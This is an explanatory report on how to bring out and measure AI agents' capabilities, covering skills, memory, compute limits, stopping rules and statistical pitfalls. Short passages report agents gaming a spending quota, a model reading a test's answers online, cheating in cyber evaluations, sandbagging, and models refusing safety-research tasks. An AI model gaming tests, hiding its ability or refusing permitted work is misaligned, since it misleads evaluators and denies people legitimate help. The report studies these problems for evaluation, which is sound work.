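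The customers also grew tired of pressing for deals. Suppose they had asked for 40 discounts a week, Claudius had granted half, and each had cost $5, for a weekly loss of $100. If they later asked for only 10, the loss would fall to $25 even if Claudius were as easy to persuade as before. Claudius could still be exploited when Anthropic handed the shop to Wall Street Journal reporters, who found new ways to get goods for free. Anthropic's opinions on what worked come from people who watched the shop closely, so they are good guides to what to try first, but measuring each effect would have required switching the changes on and off separately.

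### Instructions, procedures and tools

An instruction helps most when it gives the model information it could not have worked out. In a set of experiments from June 2026, an agent had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model produce poems a hidden judge would like. The agent could learn the judge's taste only from a limited number of scores. The researchers added a note that near-perfect scores were possible and that a score around 4 was far from the best. With GPT-5.5 as the agent and a limit of 1,000 scores, this note alone raised the result from 0.133 to 0.412 on the researchers' normalised scale. The note also helped Claude Opus 4.6, which learned more from each score without using more of them.

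Part of that gain came from the researchers knowing, and telling the agent, that a very good answer existed. The lamp shop's owner doesn't know whether the agent can resolve 95% of emails, and an agent that wrongly believes it can may keep pressing customers whose cases need a person. The researchers also tested a long instruction that only urged the agent to really try, and it had no positive effect.

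Extra instructions cost money even when they don't help, because the model processes them in every run. Gloaguen (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested the instruction files that programmers write to introduce coding agents to a software project. The files did not generally raise the success rate, and they increased the cost of running the agent by over 20% on average. The agents followed the instructions well, but general overviews of the project didn't help them. The files were still useful for stating unusual local rules, such as the lamp shop's rule on broken lamps. A three-page description of the shop's website probably wouldn't be useful.

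Unlike an instruction, a required procedure makes the agent carry out a step before it can continue. This helps when the step produces information, as the price check did, but backfires when the agent can satisfy the rule without doing the work. In the poem experiments, one version of the scaffold told the agent that final scoring would unlock only after it had spent 95% of its budget, so the agent rescored the same prompts in very large batches to reach the quota. Another version answered every submission with a message to work harder. In 13 of 15 such runs, the agent said it had run out of ideas and stopped spending, with more than half its budget left on average.

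A better tool can make an instruction unnecessary. If the stock list shows the purchase cost, the agent doesn't need to be told to remember it, and a payment link does more to prevent unpaid orders than a warning about dishonest customers. But each tool also gives the agent a new way to do damage, as Bottleneck Labs found when its agents used a payment service to invoice strangers. The lamp shop's $100 refund limit should be built into the refund tool, which can enforce it, because the model may not always follow a limit in its instructions.

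### Memory

Claudius went back to discount codes days after abolishing them. Memory should prevent this kind of mistake, but a wrong note can do harm again on every later job. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent writes down a faulty lesson, follows it, and then draws a new lesson with the same fault from that run. The paper's alternative keeps records of past runs and their outcomes, and writes fresh guidance from them for each new task. It had a higher overall success rate on held-out tasks than the other memory designs compared, and the lowest average cost for model calls.

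*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examines tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with it. A second model compared the runs and traced 52% of the failures to a note that the agent had followed. In 20% of the cases the note was wrong. In others it was sound but did not apply to the task, or the agent misused it. Some of the remaining 48% may be due to chance, because an agent that solves a task 80% of the time will solve it three times in a row about half the time.

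Agents also ignore good notes. In a test with hard tasks in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved notes contained the correct, up-to-date value in 55 runs, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Outdated records also significantly harmed one of the memory designs the paper tested. The lamp shop's note that a courier is on strike will be wrong within weeks, so each note should have a date and a link to the case it came from, so that the agent can check them before relying on the note.

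An agent sometimes does better with less to remember. In the poem experiments, clearing the agent's working record at intervals gave the best results. One method started a fresh agent whenever the old one submitted an answer, and gave it a summary and the saved results. Together with the note about achievable scores and some advice on method, this roughly doubled the score at every budget. Part of the improvement came from extra computing, since at a budget of 1,000 scores the agent used about 2.4 times as many tokens with the resets as with the notes alone. The tasks also all had a score that the agent could check repeatedly, whereas a shop rarely gets such quick feedback on whether a customer will return.

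### Skills

A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of job, sometimes with scripts, templates and reference documents. The agent sees only each skill's name and a short description until it opens one. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 87 tasks, ranging from office work to natural science, with and without skills that people had selected for each task. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

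In the three combinations Li and colleagues tested, agents that had to write their own skills before starting scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some never opened the skills they had written, some spent so much effort writing them that they had too little left for the task, and some followed confident but wrong advice. An owner who asks an agent to write its own skills should therefore have someone who knows the job correct them.

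In *SkillJuror*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the layout of a skill matters when its content stays the same. They ran GPT-5.4 five times on each of 82 tasks under three conditions. The pass rate was 29.0% without guidance, 42.0% with all the guidance in a single file, and 46.1% when a short main file pointed to supporting documents that the agent could open as needed. Guidance clearly helped, but the evidence that reorganising it helps is much weaker. The 4.1-point gain from reorganising has a margin of error of 6.0 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a small loss to a gain of 10 points. The new layout did better than the single file on 23 tasks, worse on 15 and the same on 44. Counting failed attempts, each solved task cost $2.05 without guidance, $1.28 with the single file and $1.31 with the reorganised version.

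Guidance made a smaller measured difference in a cybersecurity trial. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 180 runs in which an agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to solve 15 hacking challenges, three times at each of four levels of guidance. The agent succeeded in 35 of 45 runs with almost no guidance and 39 of 45 with the most, a difference of 8.9 percentage points. The 95% interval, −6.8 to +24.6 points, includes both zero and the 16.6-point average gain in SkillsBench. A trial would need about 290 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 8.9 points, and this one had 45. Chacko and colleagues therefore don't claim that guidance has no effect.

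Chacko and colleagues offer two explanations for the small gain from guidance. The agent's tools returned precise error messages within seconds, which may have given it the same information as the guidance. Alternatively, the challenges may have been too easy, since the agent already solved 77.8% of them with almost no guidance. Only a harder set of tasks could distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers propose one with both detailed and crude tool feedback.

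A skill that suits one agent can hinder another. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 87 tasks. Skills raised the average score in all nine combinations, by 4.6 to 19.5 points, but on 32 tasks the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. The figure of 32 probably overstates the problem, because each condition had only three runs and chance alone can produce this pattern. If every combination solved a task half the time, with or without skills, there would still be about a 95% chance that at least one combination appeared to gain and another to lose.

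Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence by examining individual runs. The skills provided for one task, scheduling exams, recommended a demanding mathematical method. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the task in all three runs without the skills, once by using a simpler search, but ran out of time in all three runs with them. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills. In one of them, it switched from the recommended method to a simpler one when its program stopped.

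Cheng and colleagues also tested how to choose among published skills. For each of 23 tasks, they took the five most relevant candidates and reranked them by how many of the task's steps each one covered. The pass rate with the new first choice was 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points higher than with the old one. In one task, the agent had to clean up laboratory results in mixed units. The skill that looked most relevant could convert units only if the user already knew them, but working out the units was a large part of the task.

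In these studies, people usually chose the right skill for the agent or told it to use the ones supplied. A working agent often has to find the right skill in a library full of irrelevant ones. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests this by comparing agents with no skill, a hand-picked skill, and an installed library that they search themselves. The difference between the last two measures how much the agent loses by having to search. The benchmark runs each condition with memory on and off, in four scaffolds and with 11 models, which makes 264 combinations. Running each combination three times on each of four tasks gives 3,168 runs.

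The results are not out yet, but the design is useful to anyone running a trial. It treats memory as a separate factor because an agent that remembers its first attempt can't make an independent second one. If a company tests a new skill while the agent still has last week's notes, it can't tell whether the skill or the notes helped. The study has only four tasks, from materials science and biology, so readers will learn more from it about how the factors interact than about office work in general.

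### Several agents with separate roles

Splitting a job among agents gives each one less to read and a narrower set of tools. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, holding instructions, tools and computing equal. Teams scored up to 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis that divides into separate parts, and up to 70.0% lower on planning in which each step depends on the last. Mistakes multiplied 17.2-fold when agents worked independently, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work. Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks.

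Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested that rule in about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations with airline, retail and telecom customers. One agent talked to the customer and planned, another used the database, and a third advised on company policy. Given the same budget of output tokens, the team scored 28 points lower on average than a single agent with the same model. When Yang and Shi removed the budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

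However, this team's planning agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and its database agent carried out only about a quarter of its orders to change records exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a repair but did not rerun the full experiment with it, so the 28 points include the effect of this serious fault in the setup. A shop could easily make the same mistake, because splitting up a job means deciding what each agent needs to know.

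Many favourable results for teams also compare them with a single agent that is given less computing power. *PACE* (2026) reviews 360 comparisons in which the single agent could make several attempts, and the teams trailed by about 5 points on average. But coordination can help on long tasks, as *AgentRadio* (2026) shows. One agent on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 32.3%, the best of six independent attempts scored 37.9%, and four cooperating agents scored 62.1% at nearly the same cost as the six attempts. The cooperating agents could follow one another's progress while they worked, which may matter more than their number.

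Project Vend fits this pattern. Clothius had its own job and tools, and its work depended little on Claudius's. Cash had to judge Claudius's decisions using the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks it shared many of Claudius's blind spots. For the lamp shop, an agent that handles courier claims is a more promising addition than a second copy of the model that approves refunds. A refund tool that checks the order date would cost less than either.

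### More computing per task

Paying for longer reasoning is the easiest change to make, since it is often a single setting. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) compared it with written guidance in the form of skills. Claude Opus 5.5 first worked through each task, and software turned its successful runs into skills. Three cheaper models then did the same tasks with and without those skills, at several levels of reasoning effort. The table shows the pass rate with skills at the lowest effort, then without skills at the highest.

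| Test | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer service | 21.6% / 38.9% | 28.9% / 43.3% | 50.8% / 46.4% |
| Everyday apps | 87.3% / 91.4% | 94.8% / 92.7% | 97.3% / 91.8% |
| Office operations under written policies | 37.9% / 33.3% | 45.3% / 35.8% | 56.8% / 49.9% |

Guidance in the form of skills helped more than extra reasoning in six of the nine cases, including all three on office operations. Extra reasoning helped two of the models more than skills did on the banking tasks, where the agent has to search a knowledge base for tools it can't see at first. Skills raised the pass rate at every level of reasoning effort, so the two changes also worked together.

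Chalef and colleagues work for Zep, which sells the software that wrote the skills. The cheaper models also repeated the tasks that Opus had already done, and on the banking tasks that Opus never solved, the gain was only 0.6 points. The experiment therefore shows how much guidance helps with recurring work, such as the lamp shop's refund emails, but provides much less evidence about new problems.

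Several attempts at one task help only if someone can tell which attempt was best. A programmer can run six versions of a program and keep the one that passes the tests. The shop can draft six replies to a customer but can send only one, and it won't know until later whether the customer was satisfied. Spending limits also don't ensure that an agent uses its full budget. In the poem experiments, the agent used a smaller share of its budget as the budget grew.

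### When setup work pays

The effect of any change is the number of failures it fixes minus the number of successes it breaks:

net gain = F × a × r − (100 − F) × b

F is the number of failures per 100 jobs, a is the share of failures with the cause that the change addresses, r is the share of those failures that the change fixes, and b is the share of earlier successes that it spoils. Suppose the lamp shop's agent fails on 35 of 100 emails, 60% of the failures come from rules it doesn't know, a guidance file fixes 70% of these, and the file spoils 4% of the emails the agent used to handle correctly. The gain is 14.7 − 2.6, or about 12 emails. If the agent fails on only 10, the gain from the same file is 4.2 − 3.6, or less than one email.

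The value of a skill depends on how much the model already knows. In SkillsBench, skills added 28.8 points in natural science, where methods are specialised, but 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, which models have been trained on far more. A small lamp shop's own rules appear nowhere in a model's training data, so even a very capable model needs them in writing. A skill's value also depends on how soon the model gets feedback. If Chacko and colleagues' first explanation is right, a refund tool that rejects a wrong order number at once makes written advice on order numbers nearly useless. Advice about what to promise customers would be more useful, because a complaint about a broken promise may arrive weeks later.

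The value of r depends on whether the model can follow the guidance, so a weak model doesn't always gain the most. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 gained more from skills than the much weaker Qwen3.5-27B in all three scaffolds. As for b, Chalef and colleagues' skills moved 73 to 94 of the 625 office tasks from mostly failing to mostly passing, depending on the model and its effort, and 14 to 32 the other way. One of their skills for everyday apps merged two tasks with opposite rules but kept only one rule, so it gave the wrong advice for the other task.

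An owner can estimate F and a before writing anything by reading fifty failed emails and sorting them by cause. If half failed because the agent couldn't see the courier's tracking page, the agent needs a tool that can read the page before it needs a new manual. More reasoning wouldn't help, since the agent would still be guessing. To find b, the team has to rerun emails the agent already handled well, because testing only the failures it is trying to fix won't show what it has broken.

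## Deciding how much effort is enough

Every round of fixes to an agent turns up new failures, so a team can always find a reason to keep working. It should decide before it starts how much work it will do and what will make it stop. A team that decides along the way can keep improving an agent it likes and give up early on one it doesn't, and the final scores won't show that the agents received unequal effort.

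For a claim about typical use, the team stops once it has spent what an ordinary buyer would, even if the agent is still improving. A claim about the agent's ceiling needs both a spending limit and a way to tell when more work no longer helps.

### Counting the effort

| Measure | What to count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Person-hours | Time spent building, reading failures and rewriting, and who spent it | An engineer who knows the model gets more out of an hour |
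| Versions tried | Every setup that got a score, including the ones the team dropped | Some versions differ by one word, others by a whole new tool |
| Computing | Tokens used while tuning, and the limit on each final run | The quality of the ideas the team tested |
| Cost | Wages plus computing at list prices | Work that others did earlier, such as building a ready-made scaffold |

Suppose the lamp shop pays an engineer $60 an hour for 60 hours, and the engineer tries 12 versions of the agent on 145 old emails at 10 cents an email. The engineer costs $3,600 and the computing $174, so the shop should mainly limit the engineer's hours. Computing costs much more for an agent that runs a whole business. In Bottleneck Labs' September trial, each agent used about $405 of computing in at most 72 hours. Testing 12 versions five times each at that rate would cost $24,300 and take up to 36 days, even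 with each version's five runs going at once. Few teams will do that. They can tune the agent on shorter pieces of the job, such as writing an advertisement or answering a supplier, but then they don't know whether the gains carry over to the whole business.

The team also has to limit the computing in each run, and a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, models solved about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks only when the limit exceeded 10 million tokens, and success on software tasks rose about 25% when the limit went from 1 million to 10 million.

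A few extra steps make less difference on ordinary tasks. Kirgis (2025), in *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, found that five extra steps raised an agent's chance of success by only 3%. The agents failed mainly because of faulty tool calls, wrongly formatted answers and restrictions in their environment, which extra steps often can't fix.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a way to check whether a token limit is too low. METR plots an agent's score at each level of token use, counting a run as a failure until it has finished. If the curve is still climbing at the limit, the agent may need more tokens. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code had not clearly flattened at 8 million tokens, so METR reran the test with 32 million, and the result barely changed. A climbing curve is therefore a reason to rerun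 the test with a higher limit, though the original limit may turn out to have been high enough.

### METR's stopping rule

In 2024, METR published guidelines for testing dangerous capabilities that include an early stopping rule. Testers improve the agent on a development set of tasks and keep a separate test set for the final score. They read the failures on the development set and sort them into three types.

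- *Spurious failures* have little to do with ability, and a small fix removes them on almost every task. A bug might cut off the agent's instructions, or the agent might do half a refund and suggest that somebody else finish it. The team must fix all of these.
- *Real failures* have no obvious fix. The lamp shop's agent might misjudge whether a photo shows damage from the journey. The team tries in good faith to reduce these failures on the development set and accepts the ones that remain in the final test.
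- *Tradeoffs* have an easy fix that could cause trouble on other tasks. If the agent rechecks every step, it makes fewer mistakes but may run out of tokens on long complaints. The team can reduce these on the development set or correct them wherever they occur.

The team can stop once it has fixed every spurious failure and dealt with all the other major types of failure. It can also stop if it has dealt with the five most important types and new ones keep appearing.

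An outsider can check the rule because it depends on what went wrong, not on how long the team worked. METR recommends summarizing every failed run in the final test, and a reviewer can read the record to check whether the team classified each failure correctly. Classifying the failures still takes judgement. METR called its recommendations informed guesses, and it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way when it wrote them.

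METR's procedure lets the team correct spurious failures even in the final test, by rerunning the task, patching the fault and letting the agent continue, or counting the run as a success. This doesn't suit every commercial trial. Suppose the lamp shop's agent resolves 35 of 50 test emails, fails on 6 because the order lookup crashed, and fails on 9 for other reasons. Its score is 70%. Counting the six crashes as successes raises it to 82%, but that assumes the agent would have resolved all six. It resolved 35 of the other 44, so a rerun with a working lookup would probably bring the total to about 40, or 80%. The rerun score is the right one for a ceiling claim. For a typical-use claim, the right score is 70%, because the crashes are part of what the buyer gets.

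METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to do so.

### Guidance since 2025

The AI Security Institute's protocol, published in July 2025, includes a checklist for designing the experiment, with a baseline, a choice of analysis and a small pilot study. The checklist also covers elicitation itself, which involves finding and fixing glaring failures, making sure the agent uses its tools properly, and exhausting the prompting techniques that might help. Staff record failed attempts as well as successful ones so that colleagues don't repeat them. Working through known techniques is easier to plan than METR's rule because the team can estimate how long the list will take, but the team never tries techniques that aren't on the list.

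*Best Practice* (2026), a joint document from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including Britain, the United States and the European Union, goes further on record-keeping. Evaluators record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score, and they keep the settings they dropped. The document also describes preregistration, in which the team writes, reviews and approves its experiment plans and a draft of its results report before it starts work with the model.

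The network defines elicitation as bringing out ability to the level that suits the test's purpose, which may be below the maximum. This definition fits claims about typical use better than METR's guidelines do. The network's document formally excludes tests of agents, which raise extra problems such as scaffold design, but notes that the same practices apply to many of them. It builds on a draft from NIST, the American standards agency. The draft, described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, was open for comment until March 2026. The network leaves open which steps evaluators with little money should prioritize.

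Evaluators also have to decide how many times to repeat the finished test. In 2026, UK AISI released optstop, a tool that keeps repeating tests whose estimates are still uncertain and stops when the estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves compute, but it can't show whether another week of tuning would improve the agent.

A buyer can use a simpler rule, which is to compare the cost of each round of work with its savings. The lamp shop's engineers got 50, 62, 70, 74, 75 and 75 emails resolved per 100 in successive rounds. Each round of 20 hours costs $1,200, and each extra email resolved per 100 saves about $30 a month. The round from 62 to 70 pays for itself in five months, while the round from 70 to 74 takes ten months. If the owner expects a better model in six months, the engineers should stop at 70. A supplier with a hundred such shops should continue past 70, because four extra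 emails per 100 save its customers a total of $12,000 a month.

### The European code and whom it binds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the most specific official minimums for elicitation effort. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of work. The code's safety and security chapter covers "systemic risks" from the most advanced of them, including large cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with biological weapons.

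Under Appendix 3.2, companies that sign the chapter must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its testers. The code's examples are adjusting the computing per task, the scaffold and the tools, rewriting prompts and training the model further. The signatories must at least match two standards:

1. what the relevant malicious users could get out of the model;
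2. the expected use of the model, for example by testing it with scaffolds and tools equivalent to those in products that the company plans to build with it.

Under Appendix 3.4 of the code, the evaluation team needs enough time to design, debug, run and analyse its tests. The code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. That is 320 hours for two people working full time, though only part of it would go into elicitation. The team also needs enough computing for long runs and repeats, and enough engineers to find bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

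The chapter applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to the lamp shop or to a supplier that puts somebody else's model into a scaffold. The EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, presumes systemic risk when a company has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The code is also voluntary. The same site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that providers may show in other ways that they meet the Act, and that the Commission's enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

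Commercial testers can still borrow from the code. Signatories have to meet both of its standards, which resemble a ceiling claim and a typical-use claim.

### The best of several versions

A team that tries several versions usually reports the best one. The best of twenty tends to score higher than the best of three, even if the twenty contain no better ideas. A buyer who will try only one version needs to know how much of the reported score came from the number of attempts.

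Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, developed a way to calculate this for the language software of that time, which predates today's agents. The expected best score of k versions, drawn at random from those the team tried, is:

E[max] = sum over scores s of s × (F(s)^k − F(s−)^k)

F(s) is the share of versions that scored s or less, and F(s−) is the share that scored below s. F(s)^k is the chance that all k draws score s or less. Subtracting the chance that they all score below s leaves the chance that the best of them scores exactly s.

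Suppose a team tried five versions, which scored 20, 25, 30, 35 and 50%. For three draws, the calculation is:

| Score s | F(s) | F(s)³ | Chance that s is the best of three | Score × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.056 | 1.40 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.216 | 0.152 | 4.56 |
| 35 | 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.296 | 10.36 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.488 | 24.40 |

The last column adds up to about 41%. The answer is the plain average, 32%, for one draw and about 45% for five. So a supplier can truthfully report 50%, while a buyer who tries a single version of the same kind should expect 32%.

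The figure for five draws is below 50% because the formula allows the same version to be drawn more than once, so five draws miss the best version about a third of the time. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate is biased and found that it tends to be too low. Drawing without repeats removes the bias and gives 43.5% for three versions and 50% for five. With so few versions, both methods depend heavily on the one that scored 50%.

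The formula also assumes the versions are independent attempts. Engineers usually build each version on the last, so their fifth is better than their first for reasons other than luck. A record of the score after each round describes their work better than the formula does. The formula suits cases like a dozen shops each writing their own instructions for the same agent.

The ranking of two agents can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Suppose agent A has the five scores above and agent B's versions score 36, 38, 40, 41 and 43%.

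| Versions tried | Agent A, expected best | Agent B, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| 5 | 44.6% | 42.2% |

B is the better choice for a shop that has only one afternoon, while A is better for a company that can try five versions. Someone who sees only the best scores, 50% for A and 43% for B, would choose A in both cases.

Dodge and colleagues compared two programs that sorted sentences by sentiment. One used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and the other used a neural network. They tried 50 random settings for each. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for up to about 10 settings, and the network was ahead after that, with a best result of 40.5% against 39.8%. Training the network once took 39 seconds on a graphics processor, while training logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor. Ten attempts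 with the network therefore took as long as 250 with logistic regression, so a comparison at equal time favours logistic regression far more than a comparison at equal attempts.

The ranking of three other methods in the same paper depended only on the time budget. The simplest was best for budgets under two hours, a more elaborate one was best between about six hours and a day, and the one that needed the most training was best at ten days.

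### Tuning to the test

More attempts can also raise the score without improving the agent at all. Suppose a team makes 20 versions that would all resolve 40% of emails in the long run, and tests each on the same 50 emails. Chance moves each score up or down by a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or 6.9 points. The highest of 20 such scores lies on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

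40 + 1.87 × 6.9 ≈ 53%

The team has gained 13 points by picking the luckiest version. With 200 emails, this false gain shrinks to between 6 and 7 points. It is also smaller when the versions behave alike, because they then tend to succeed and fail on the same emails.

Testing on held-out tasks removes the apparent gain. If the team tests the winning version once on 50 new emails, its expected score is 40% again. The International Network calls tuning on the tasks that produce the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 2 to 5 tasks for first experiments, 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the final score.

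A shop with 200 old emails could split them into sets of 5, 145 and 50. But if the agent resolves 75% of the last 50, the margin of error is 12 points either way, so the owner can't tell whether its true rate is closer to 65% or 85%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 290 emails. The shop receives 40 a day, so the team can stop changing the agent and test it on the emails that arrive over the next eight days, which can't have been used to tune it.

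Held-out tasks work only once. If a team sees the final score, works on the agent some more and tests it again on the same tasks, they have become tuning tasks. According to METR, if the agent does much better on the development set than on the test set, and especially if it fails in different ways, the team has probably fitted it too closely to the development tasks. METR then suggests also testing a less tuned version, because the extra tuning may have made the agent worse at new tasks.

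Agents can also find the answers themselves. In one run that Kirgis describes, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the web page of the test it was taking and read the answer there. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a score jumps after a small change, the team should read the successful runs before trusting the result. Keeping the tasks secret also helps. In 2026, NIST started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen (Bordoloi, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*, 2026).

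### Equal effort for the agents compared

When a trial compares two agents, the team can't just tune each one until it is satisfied, because it may hold one of them to a lower standard. "Equal effort" can mean spending the same number of hours on each agent, using the same method for both, or getting the best performance out of each.

Giving each agent *equal hours* is easy to plan and check, and it suits a buyer who has two weeks to set up whichever product it chooses. But a team that has worked with model A for a year brings that experience to the trial, and Dodge and colleagues point out that the past experience behind a popular method is often impossible to measure. What the team learns from the first agent also helps with the second, though alternating between the agents can reduce this effect.

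With an *equal method*, every agent gets the same instructions, the same number of versions and the same token limit. Other people can repeat the test, and nobody can accuse the team of favouring one agent. UK AISI uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens on its shorter cyber tasks. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, UK AISI keeps the limit so that results stay comparable, although it knows that the limit reduces the models' performance. But one set of instructions may suit only one of the agents. The International Network advises keeping the grading identical in every comparison, and letting prompts and settings differ when the aim is to learn what each model can do.

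Testing *each agent at its best* is the right choice for a ceiling claim, but it costs the most and relies on the team's judgement about when each agent has reached its best. METR's February test shows how uncertain that judgement can be. Critics had suspected that METR underestimated models by running them in its own general-purpose scaffolds instead of the products that AI companies had built for them. METR compared the two, giving each scaffold the same number of tokens, and resampled the results many times to see how often each came out ahead. Claude Code beat METR's plain loop for Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. OpenAI's Codex beat METR's scaffold for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. METR thinks one reason is that both products are built for people who check the work as it happens. It also says that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early,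 might have improved their results moderately.

A comparison with unequal effort is still useful if the agent that received less work wins. Suppose agent A resolves 80% of held-out emails after 20 hours of work, and agent B resolves 68% after 60 hours. A is better, because more work on it would only widen the gap, as long as the work doesn't make A worse. If B had won, the reason could be the agent or the extra 40 hours. Dodge and colleagues found signs of this problem in a 2018 paper that introduced a new program for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Matching the new program's score would take about 20 random attempts at tuning, while matching the simplest rival's would take two. With many attempts for each, all the programs improved substantially and their order changed.

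### When the score stops rising

When performance levels off, the team may simply have run out of ideas, and METR doesn't ask evaluators to rule this out. It accepts that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might produce a large gain within a week.

The model may also be holding back. It may do so openly, by refusing a task or doing only part of it. A more serious problem is sandbagging, in which the model deliberately performs below its ability and hides this.

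In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for sabotage by four leading models working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed case. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research, giving reasons such as concern about its direction. Counting only finished tasks would therefore underestimate what both models can do. Both could also tell a test from real use when asked. This ability makes it possible for them to behave differently in tests, but it does not show that they do.

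The International Network warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and considers how to measure this unspoken awareness an open research question. UK AISI tried ten ways of detecting sandbagging in December 2025. METR recommends, but does not require, checking the evaluation procedure with a password-locked model, which researchers have trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a certain password. The team runs its whole procedure without the password. If the model scores as high as it would with the password, the procedure can bring out at least this kind of hidden ability.

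The lamp shop is much more likely to meet the mild form. In METR's February test, GPT-5 often ended its work in Codex by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. An agent with the same habit might ask a customer's permission to issue a refund and then wait for an answer that never comes. The shop can check for such behaviour by running the same 145 emails twice, once with instructions that mention a test and once with instructions that describe an ordinary working day. A difference of less than about ten points between the two scores could easily be chance.

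## Choosing the operators and measuring their skill

An agent can work well for one person and badly for another, even after the team has finished tuning it. Trial reports often describe their operators in a single word, such as "expert" or "novice", which can refer to any of three abilities.

### Three abilities

*Knowing the job* means being able to do it without the agent. For example, an assistant who has answered the lamp shop's email for ten years knows that the courier pays for a broken lamp only if the customer photographs the box. *Instructing* means phrasing that knowledge so that the agent acts on it. *Noticing errors* means, for instance, seeing that a fluent, polite reply promises a refund the shop doesn't owe.

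People can have one of these abilities without the others. The experienced assistant may tell the agent to "be sensible about refunds", because after ten years the sensible choice seems obvious. An engineer who has built a dozen agents may write precise instructions that require customers to return broken lamps, which costs the shop more than the lamps are worth. Either of them may approve forty replies without reading them.

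A team can measure each ability before the trial with a short test.

| Ability | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the job | Answer 30 old emails without the agent | Share of answers the owner accepts |
| Instructing | Write instructions for a standard agent, which then handles 50 old emails the person hasn't seen | Share of emails resolved |
| Noticing errors | Review 80 of the agent's replies, 20 of which contain a known error | Share of errors caught, and share of good replies rejected |

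In the instructing test, everyone gets the same model, tools and emails, so only their instructions differ. The agent should work through the emails about three times with each person's instructions to reduce the effect of chance. At 10 cents an email, this costs $15 per person. If the job includes several kinds of work, the test should too, since someone who writes good instructions for refunds may write poor ones for courier claims.

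The test for noticing errors needs one score for wrong replies caught and another for right replies spoiled, because a person who rejects every reply catches every error. Suppose the agent gets 80 of 100 replies right. An operator who fixes 60% of the wrong replies and spoils 15% of the right ones gains 12 and loses 12, so the checks take time and bring no net improvement. If a better agent gets 90 right, the same operator fixes 6 and spoils 13 or 14, so the results would be better without the checks. The planted errors should be mistakes the agent has really made, since invented ones tend to be too obvious. With only 20 planted errors, the score of someone who catches 15 has a margin of error of 19 percentage points either way, so the test can identify people who aren't reading the replies but can't rank the careful ones.

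### Why people's ratings of themselves are weak evidence

Asking people how good they are with AI is quick and free, but those who don't notice an agent's mistakes have no reason to rate themselves low.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, show how often this might happen. They sampled about 27,000 conversations from a public collection of ChatGPT transcripts, dated May 2023 to July 2025. AI models labelled how skilfully each user worked with the chatbot, how hard the task was and whether the chatbot failed. They set aside two large batches of unusual transcripts, which left 20,969. The chatbots are several generations old, so the failure rates are out of date, but the pattern of who noticed the failures may well still hold.

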